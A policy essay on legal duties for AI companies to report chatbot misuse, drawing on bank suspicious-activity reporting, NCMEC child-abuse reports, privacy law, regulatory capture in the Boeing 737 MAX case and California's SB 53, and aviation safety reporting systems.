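The same calculation applies to the chatbot company. If a report costs it $100 and the authorities would find out about half of the dangerous users it concealed, then with a penalty of $1 million, the company would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 0.02% chance of being dangerous. It would report the 11,000 people who passed the first review, but not the 990,000 whom reviewers dismissed, because only about 0.01% of those are dangerous. With a penalty of $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.002%, and the company would report all of the roughly one million people.

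Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $1,000 would raise the reporting threshold under the higher penalty to 0.022%, so the company would again not report the users whom reviewers had dismissed. But the fee would also make monitoring more expensive and strengthen the company's incentive not to look for misuse.

In a 2006 working paper, Takáts pointed out that American fines and reports had both risen while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen. That fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for many other reasons.

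*Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied Italian banks in the years after Italy told them to rely more on their own judgement of risk. It concluded that false alarms had probably increased and missed cases had fallen. It inferred the fall in missed cases from a model rather than observing it, but if this is right, over-reporting has a benefit as well as a drawback.

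Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that Italian authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. The inspected banks later filed more reports, both high-quality and poor, especially if the authorities had demanded changes or proposed a penalty. The economists work for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, which carry out these inspections, so they had some interest in a favourable result. Still, their finding suggests that pressure to report doesn't have to ruin the reports if inspectors also look at how a bank decides what to report.

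### The duty to report child abuse material

The closest existing duty to report users' misuse concerns the sexual exploitation of children. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires online companies to report apparent child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after learning of them. Companies may also report crimes that a user seems to be planning. The law does not require them to monitor users or search for these images.

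The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) added child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult tries to draw a child into sexual acts, to the crimes companies must report. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can now be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. Companies must also keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days.

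After the duty was broadened, reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in one year and reports of enticement by 158%, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC attributes much of this increase to the new law and thinks the figures now give a more realistic picture of trafficking. Before the law, companies evidently knew about many cases they didn't report.

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than three-quarters of them from five companies. NCMEC escalated about 53,000, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of the industry's reports contained too little information to show where the offence took place, so NCMEC could not send them to a local police force. One reason is that the law leaves the contents of a report to the company's "sole discretion", so a company can comply by submitting a nearly empty form.

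Several AI companies sent poor reports. More than half of the reports from Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, which ran Character.AI, did not show where the offence happened. NCMEC says Amazon and xAI improved considerably in early 2026.

Police may not be able to tell how urgent a case is, even from a good report. Pfefferkorn's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* summarises a Stanford study based on interviews with 66 people, including police, prosecutors and staff at online platforms. Two reports can look nearly identical to an officer, although one would lead to someone who is abusing a child and the other to no further crime.

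### Amazon's 380,000 reports

In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports that companies marked as involving generative AI, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. *The New York Times* took the increase as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images, and supporters of a Senate bill cited its article.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how Bloomberg found the real explanation in January 2026. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports after scanning material it had collected to train its AI models. The scan looked for copies of known images of real children, and Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-made images. It had also set the scan to match too much rather than too little, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives". The reports did not include the files or say where Amazon had found them.

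This resembles the defensive reporting in Takáts's model. Amazon wanted to avoid missing an image, and it lost very little by sending a useless report. NCMEC's form made the problem worse because it had a single box for generative AI. Companies ticked that box for images a user had made with AI, for real images in training data, and for written requests that a model might have refused.

The published totals are still confusing. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, of which Amazon sent 1.1 million. Another version of the page doesn't mention Amazon's reports and gives a total of "more than 400,000". The increase over 2024 is about 22-fold by the first count and sixfold by the second. In the first version, only about 7,000 reports concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse images, and about 30,000 concerned users who had tried to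 make them by uploading a file and writing a prompt. Another 133,000 contained no explanation of how AI was involved.

OpenAI filed about 75,000 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, and the number was more than two-thirds higher in the first half of 2026. A regulator designing a form for reporting AI misuse could learn from the Amazon case by requiring companies to state whether the model refused, whether a person had checked the case, and whether it came from a user or from training data.

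### Would people stop confiding in chatbots?

Some people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell anyone they know, and they may stop if they expect the AI company to report them. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Most of the people who stayed away from those articles presumably had lawful reasons to read them.

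Therapists provide a closer comparison. After the California ruling that Mark Stacey cited against OpenAI, many states required therapists to act when a patient threatened someone. In a 2014 study comparing states' homicide rates, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides by 5%. The laws may have led patients to hide violent thoughts, or therapists to avoid patients who had them. This is only one study, and a chatbot can't treat a violent patient as a therapist can. But the study shows why a legislature shouldn't assume that each additional report makes people safer.

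The reporting threshold also affects what users are willing to discuss. Users who know that a company will call the police only over a credible threat to someone's life can still talk about anger, drugs or suicidal thoughts. A vague duty to report "concerning" conversations would give them good reason to keep quiet.

### When a company searches on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, so a company can generally scan its own service without a warrant. But if the government orders the search, a court may treat the company as a government agent. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the amendment to private railways that tested workers for drugs and alcohol under federal rules.

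A law that made AI companies scan every conversation for crimes could make those crimes harder to prosecute. Defendants would argue that the company had searched them for the government without a warrant, and judges might exclude the evidence. Appeals courts have generally accepted evidence from companies that chose to scan for child abuse images. Prosecutors can more easily argue that this choice was voluntary because current law explicitly doesn't require companies to search.

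Human review can also matter in court. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that an officer should have had a warrant before opening images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because nobody at Google had looked at them. Some other appeals courts have allowed police to open such images without a warrant. If AI companies forwarded automatically flagged material that no employee had read, police might need a warrant to open each report.

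This makes it harder to deal with companies that avoid looking for misuse, since the obvious solution is to make them monitor. A legislature could require companies to measure misuse and give the regulator only totals, but let the companies decide which users to report to the police. The railway case offers some support for this approach, because the Supreme Court upheld the tests without warrants on the grounds that their purpose was to prevent accidents, not to prosecute workers. It is uncertain how judges would treat a similar rule for private conversations.

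EU law sets different limits. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data and may use no more of it than its purpose requires. Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences, health, political opinions and sexuality, all of which people discuss with chatbots. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of whom every customer contacted. That law did not cover what people said, so a duty to store every chatbot conversation would be harder to defend.

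The EU's Digital Services Act shows how a law can require some reports without general surveillance. It bars governments from giving online services a general duty to monitor. But a service that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The act was written with websites and social media in mind, and applying it to chatbots is awkward.

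### How governments could misuse the data

A database of users' worst conversations would attract officials whose work has nothing to do with AI safety. FinCEN's partners searched its bank data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. Anthony argues that those searches should have required warrants. The law does not require them, and most of the searches may have been reasonable, but the number shows how heavily agencies use such data once they have it.

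Government demand for AI users' data is already growing. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 224 requests for account details and similar information in the second half of 2025. OpenAI received 620 in the first half of 2026. Emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. OpenAI had disclosed data in response to only one of the earlier 10, so the company sometimes acts as a check on the government. It couldn't do so if the government already had the conversations.

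A government could use reports of AI misuse against journalists, protesters or immigrants, and a later government could do so even if the one that collected them did not. China's reporting duty already covers political speech that democracies protect. Reports can also leak. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and its partners published an investigation based on more than 2,000 suspicious activity reports, after a FinCEN official had given such reports to a journalist. No court had tested the suspicions about people and companies in those reports.

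### Methods that others could copy

A detailed account of misuse can teach more people how to do it. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied a similar problem in 2011, using security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When someone disclosed a software flaw without first giving the maker time to fix it, attacks started sooner and reached slightly more of the possible targets. But the total number of attacks fell slightly, perhaps because defenders also reacted sooner.

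A company can often follow the same practice for a jailbreak and publish the method once it has fixed its model. This works less well if the same prompt still works on other companies' models or on models that people run on their own computers. It works even less well for instructions for making a pathogen, because nobody can fix the weakness they exploit.

The danger comes mainly from publication, which companies can avoid by reporting to a regulator in confidence. For conversations about biological weapons, even a confidential copy may be an unnecessary risk. The report could instead state what kind of help the user wanted, how far they got and which safeguard failed, and the company could keep the conversation for a cleared inspector to read on site.

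### A narrower duty, and people to read the reports

Most of these objections are about sending the government large numbers of identifiable conversations. A regulator overseeing a company rarely needs them. A legislature could set different rules for three kinds of information:

| What the company sends | Recipient | Deadline | Identifies the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible, imminent threat to someone's life | Police | Hours | Yes |
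| A serious failure of safeguards | Regulator | Short notice within days, details later | No |
| Totals for flags, reviews, bans and referrals | Regulator | Every quarter | No |

The totals would not show whether a company had handled a particular user well. After a killing, investigators would still need the conversations and the reviewers' notes, which they could get with a court order. The privacy-preserving queries that return only a number would usually be enough to answer questions about trends.

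The different deadlines would also help the people who receive the reports. If a threat to kill someone tonight arrives in the same queue as a quarterly table, an overworked official may open the table first. The Frontier Model Forum wants governments' capacity to respond to grow along with the duty to report, and the American experience with bank reports supports this. Anthony cites an estimate that financial institutions spend $59 billion a year complying with the reporting laws, while FinCEN, which analyses the reports, has a budget of about $300 million. Other agencies also pay people to use the reports.

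An AI regulator could avoid some of this by charging developers for the staff who read their reports. It would be better to base the charge on revenue than on the number of reports, because charging per report would reward companies for finding less misuse. The regulator should also tell companies which reports were useful. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that financial institutions wanted more of this feedback from FinCEN. Without it, a company can't tell whether to report more cases or fewer, and its lawyers will probably choose to report more.

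A government office that receives more reports than it can read may be worse than no office. If a company files 10,000 reports in a year and one of the reported users kills someone, the company can truthfully tell a court that it warned the government, even if no one there read the report.

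## How does relying on company evidence lead to capture, and what limits it?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests or adopt the views of the industry it oversees. A regulator of AI misuse would be especially vulnerable to it because AI companies define what counts as misuse, choose which cases to describe, and employ most of the people who have read enough flagged conversations to interpret them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from dominant technology companies, which "are not disinterested".

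Accusations of capture are easy to make but hard to prove. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) starts from a strict definition, in which an industry must, by its own intent and action, repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A lenient rule alone doesn't meet that test, because officials may have had good reasons for it.

### Favours and future jobs

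In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule costs five companies $100 million each and saves 100 million people $5 each. All five companies will hire lobbyists, but hardly any of the people who benefit will write a letter.

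*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a working paper later published as a 1991 article, explains why private information makes a regulator worth capturing. Its model has a company, an agency and Congress. The agency sometimes learns a fact about the company that Congress cannot see. It can report the fact or pretend it found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence. The company can therefore gain by buying the agency's silence.

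Outright bribes are rare. Laffont and Tirole list subtler payments, such as the hope of a job in the industry, personal friendships, and a company's restraint in not criticising the agency in public. These favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so each dollar of benefit to the official costs the company 1 + *λ* dollars. Suppose an official discovers that a developer's software misses most violent threats, and that fixing it would cost $50 million. The most the developer can offer for silence is worth

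$50 million ÷ (1 + *λ*)

to the official. If *λ* is 4, that is $10 million. Congress could outbid the company by rewarding disclosure, but no legislature will pay an inspector $10 million. It can ban favours, which raises *λ*, or it can reduce what the company stands to lose, which is the response that Laffont and Tirole emphasise.

A legislature can also make an official's silence less valuable to a developer by giving someone else access to the same facts. If there is an 80% chance that an auditor or journalist would reveal the problem anyway, the most the developer would offer falls to $2 million. California's SB 53 provides little of this protection. The public cannot see the incident reports that Cal OES receives, so an official there could keep quiet with little risk of contradiction. Nobody has shown that a developer tried to influence what Cal OES discloses.

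### Too much information

A company can also gain control of a regulator by telling it too much. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when American agencies write rules, especially on pollution. The law requires an agency to consider everything interested parties submit, and nothing limits how much they submit. As the file grows, groups with less money drop out because they cannot afford experts to read it. The agency then hears mainly from the industry.

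Capture can happen even if officials are determined to resist it and companies don't want to manipulate them. Suppose five AI developers each send a regulator 15,000 pages every quarter, or 300,000 pages a year in total. Ten officials who each read 100 pages every working day would get through about 250,000 of those pages in a year and have no time for anything else. They would probably rely on the companies' summaries, which would use the companies' categories. Even the full 300,000 pages might not include a random sample of unflagged conversations.

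*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. It found that businesses did not overwhelm officials with research. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

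Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. This is somewhat reassuring, but counting citations doesn't measure influence, and companies also meet officials privately. Anyone can check a published article cited in a comment, but usually only the company can check a claim about its users. The businesses' own research was also less settled, since 64% of the articles they cited by their own staff were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

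### A shared outlook

Kwak describes a third route, in which officials sincerely come to agree with the industry. People trust members of their own group, defer to those with high status, and adopt the views of those they know socially. These effects can be irrational. In one experiment, researchers labelled some people "stars" after a trivia quiz, more or less at random, and participants offered those people more money.

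Bank supervisors can come to identify with the companies they oversee. When staff from a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive mistook a resident official from another agency for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the official told him. Movement between regulatory and industry jobs strengthens such loyalties. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

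A shared outlook could affect which misuse cases an official thinks are serious. An official trained by OpenAI's reviewers in early 2025 might have learned to ask whether a user was planning an attack. By that test, OpenAI could have seemed right to close the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without calling the police. If the same official mostly read the companies' published reports, foreign spies might seem to account for more of the misuse than they do.

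Kwak admits that it is usually impossible to prove this kind of influence decided a policy, because officials can always give other reasons for their beliefs. The theory is therefore more useful for designing regulators than for accusing them of capture.

### How Boeing helped certify the 737 MAX

All three routes are easier to judge in aviation, where several official inquiries examined how a regulator relied on a company. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS received false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

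The FAA, America's aviation regulator, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. It had about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

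Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the program to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

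Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. A 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the staff found no evidence that the company had told the agency.

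The FAA relied on these employees to raise problems, but Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In January 2021 Boeing admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Only one of the pilots later stood trial, and a jury acquitted him. A company can deceive an agency without having captured it, so this part of the case may show only that the FAA lacked independent information.

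Other evidence looks more like capture. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. The agency had the relevant evidence by then, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, trusting Boeing and the pilots to manage the danger.

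A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and needed improvement, not replacement, though some other inquiries blamed delegation. Congress also kept delegation, but at the end of 2020 it gave the FAA a say over which company employees could act on the agency's behalf and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees' work.

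An AI regulator would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which had its own engineers and could refuse to certify an aircraft. An AI company could raise the score at which its software flags a threat and treat the change as a routine update, and most regulators would have no right to be told. A mistake in the MAX's design eventually caused two crashes that everyone could see, whereas weaker misuse detection would lead to fewer reports, which could easily look like an improvement.

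### Has industry captured AI reporting law?

The best evidence of industry influence on AI reporting comes from changes to SB 53. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes the changes made in the weeks before the bill passed in September 2025. The maximum fine for catastrophic incidents fell from $10 million to $1 million. Companies no longer had to report the theft of a model's code unless it caused physical harm, and fewer employees qualified for whistleblower protection. The bill also lost a requirement for outside audits, which an earlier version would have made annual from 2030, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee.

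Companies had access to Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill. His staff said he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic later supported the bill publicly. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. When the Public Press asked about the late amendments, Wiener said he could not recall the details. The Senate Rules Committee withheld his direct communications, which the law allowed but did not require.

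The timing and secrecy make industry influence likely, but they don't establish capture. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower whistleblower protections, saying the sponsors had tried to protect the public while taking companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Wiener also needed the governor, who had vetoed his previous bill, to sign this one, so he may have given up some provisions to save the rest.

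Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* is too generous in presenting SB 53 as enacting the recommendations of the governor's expert group. The group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, endorsed outside evaluation as well as company disclosure. The final law relies on company disclosure and drops the audits that would have helped verify it.

Political money was more visible in New York. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied the governor to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. She then proposed replacing the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. New York's current law is still somewhat stricter than California's.

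Since then, governments have moved towards more disclosure. Illinois has required audits, and California's agencies have recommended more incident reporting, as OpenAI did for models in development. A completely captured system would be unlikely to produce these changes. But some of them came after the Hugging Face break-in, so they may show only that a scandal can temporarily outweigh lobbying.

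AI policy experts tend to worry about influence that starts before anyone drafts a bill. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems governments discuss, while nine mentioned information management and seven mentioned cultural capture through status. These counts reflect the experts' concerns, not how often such influence occurs. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes industry interference together with "government complicity".

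### Experts who change sides

The author notes in Singer and colleagues' Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53 show how closely policy research, government and AI companies are connected. Among the study's 13 authors, Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, which must send incident reports to Cal OES. Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, has moved to OpenAI.

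Cuéllar had also co-led the expert report that preceded SB 53, and Singer was one of its two lead writers. The same small group therefore advised the state on what the law should do and then on how to carry it out.

None of this shows that anyone slanted their advice to get a job. The expert report supported outside evaluation and whistleblower protections, both of which can burden companies. The study also disclosed the moves, so readers can take them into account. Chen's move may make capture less likely, because Cal OES gained someone who knows the subject. The concern is that a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic or OpenAI may avoid a harsh conclusion without discussing a job with either company, and a list of past moves would not reveal this.

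### Why regulators still need the companies

A regulator that refused to deal with companies could avoid capture but would learn very little. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that scholars too readily treat close relationships between regulators and industry as harmful. Industry often has information nobody else has, and is more willing to give it to a friendly regulator. She found no clear line between capture and collaboration, and people often choose which word to use after they see the outcome.

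Reiss's main example is the FAA's voluntary programmes, in which airlines and their staff report safety problems and the agency waives penalties in return. The FAA made such agreements with 73 airlines between 1990 and 2009, and one researcher counted about 900,000 reports. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the decades, but Reiss says she cannot attribute this to the programmes because many other things changed too.

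AI companies can also be right when they argue for less regulation. A vague reporting duty could overwhelm officials with false alarms, and publishing a working jailbreak could help criminals. Such an argument is more credible when people with no stake in the industry also make it. Michael Geist, for example, opposes compulsory police referrals in Canada because he worries about privacy. A regulator should be more sceptical when a claim rests only on company data that outsiders cannot examine.

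### Why aviation separates the roles

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, therefore took over collecting the reports. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA an account. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions. They then remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the pilot's name, and add the anonymous account to a database that the FAA and the public can search.

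In return, if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days, though it can still record a violation. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than 2 million reports.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate body, investigates accidents. It can recommend changes but cannot regulate or fine anyone, and American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Because the board is independent, it can criticise the FAA. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. If the FAA alone had investigated the MAX crashes, it would have been judging its own decision to certify the aircraft.

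| Body | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Collects confidential reports and publishes them without names | Punish anyone |
| NTSB | Investigates accidents and recommends changes | Order anyone to make them |
| FAA | Makes rules, inspects and punishes | Use NASA's reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes |

Independent investigators still need company experts. The NTSB routinely invites manufacturers and airlines to help with its investigations, since they know the aircraft best, but it can punish them for abusing this access. In 2024 it cut Boeing off from information about an investigation after the company discussed the investigation with reporters without permission.

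Keeping reports separate from the enforcer weakens enforcement. NASA's reports may show that many pilots make the same mistake at one airport, but the FAA can't use them to find the worst pilots. The airline programmes that Reiss praises have a similar weakness, because a company may avoid a fine for a serious violation by reporting it. A regulator that gives up penalties also loses their deterrent effect. Wei and Heim cite a study that found complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% after states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, possibly because companies became more careful.

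An AI version could let reviewers and companies describe failures confidentially to a body that cannot fine them, while the regulator kept the right to inspect the original records. The waiver would have to exclude cases that a company had knowingly ignored. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss a threat, report the mistake after someone died, and escape punishment.

AI companies would also be harder to keep anonymous than pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, but only a few companies make frontier models, so a description of a failed safeguard could easily identify the developer. Companies might also choose not to take part. Only about 23 of 800 American railways joined a system based on NASA's, and some of those later withdrew. Wei and Heim expect competition to make AI developers similarly reluctant.

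### Which remedies would help?

A regulator needs staff who can disagree with a company's experts. von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, writes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. A regulator would not need to match every salary, because even a dozen people who could draw samples, run test accounts and question a company's statistics would make a large difference. An agency's purpose matters too. Kwak thinks bank regulators identified with bankers partly because, before 2010, no American agency existed mainly to protect consumers. An AI misuse office would have a reason to side with victims if the law made protecting them its main task.

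Rotating officials among the companies they oversee addresses personal loyalty. In the 2000s an FAA inspector warned of cracks in Southwest Airlines' aircraft, but the agency did nothing because the official in charge was close to the airline's managers. Reiss reports that FAA staff also told Southwest about inspections in advance. In 2008 the agency proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million. Assigning the official to oversee another airline earlier might have ended the relationship, although his successor would have needed time to learn how Southwest worked.

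The FAA later adopted a cooling-off rule that bars an airline, for two years, from using a former inspector who oversaw it as its representative to the agency. Inspectors can still take other jobs in the industry. An AI regulator should probably copy this narrow rule, because a complete ban would deter many of the people it needs to hire. Laffont and Tirole warn that such restrictions are costly when experts are scarce, and they quote a scholar who considered conflict-of-interest laws almost impossible to enforce. Cooling-off rules also would not cover researchers at think tanks, for whom disclosure is more practical.

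Outside groups can act when a regulator will not. In 1991 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right to take violators to court. A company would then gain less by winning over the regulator, because the group could still sue. The company might try to win over the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the group's place.

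For AI misuse, giving such a group full access would expose users' conversations. It could instead see totals, inspection reports and the reasons flags were dismissed, with names removed, and ask a court to order a closer look. A victims' organisation and a privacy organisation might want opposite things from the regulator, which is a good reason to include both.

Publishing totals lets many more people notice a problem, and makes an official's silence less valuable to the companies. The regulator should define the categories itself, or the companies' assumptions will be built into every number. Ansari cites a criticism that the EU's AI Act lets private companies make important decisions about what counts as a risk. Rivals can help check the totals. Wagner suggests setting powerful companies against each other, and an AI developer would have the knowledge and the motive to point out a competitor's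 implausible figures.

The last remedy is to give a company no credit for a claim that nobody can check. Suppose a developer says its software catches 99% of explicit threats, but lets an assessor run only 20 test conversations. The software catches all 20. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only detection rates below about 86%, so the regulator would credit the company with 86%. If the developer allowed 200 tests and the software caught them all, the figure would rise to 98.5%. If the developer allowed no tests, the regulator would treat the software's detection as unproven.

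Under this rule, a company with good software gains by letting outsiders test it, and a company that refuses can't benefit from the regulator's ignorance. The rule could be unfair to small developers that can't afford many tests, so the regulator might have to pay for them. The rule would also need a legal basis. A court is unlikely to uphold a fine imposed just because a company failed to prove that its software works, but a legislature could require such proof before a company advertises its safeguards or qualifies for lighter inspection.
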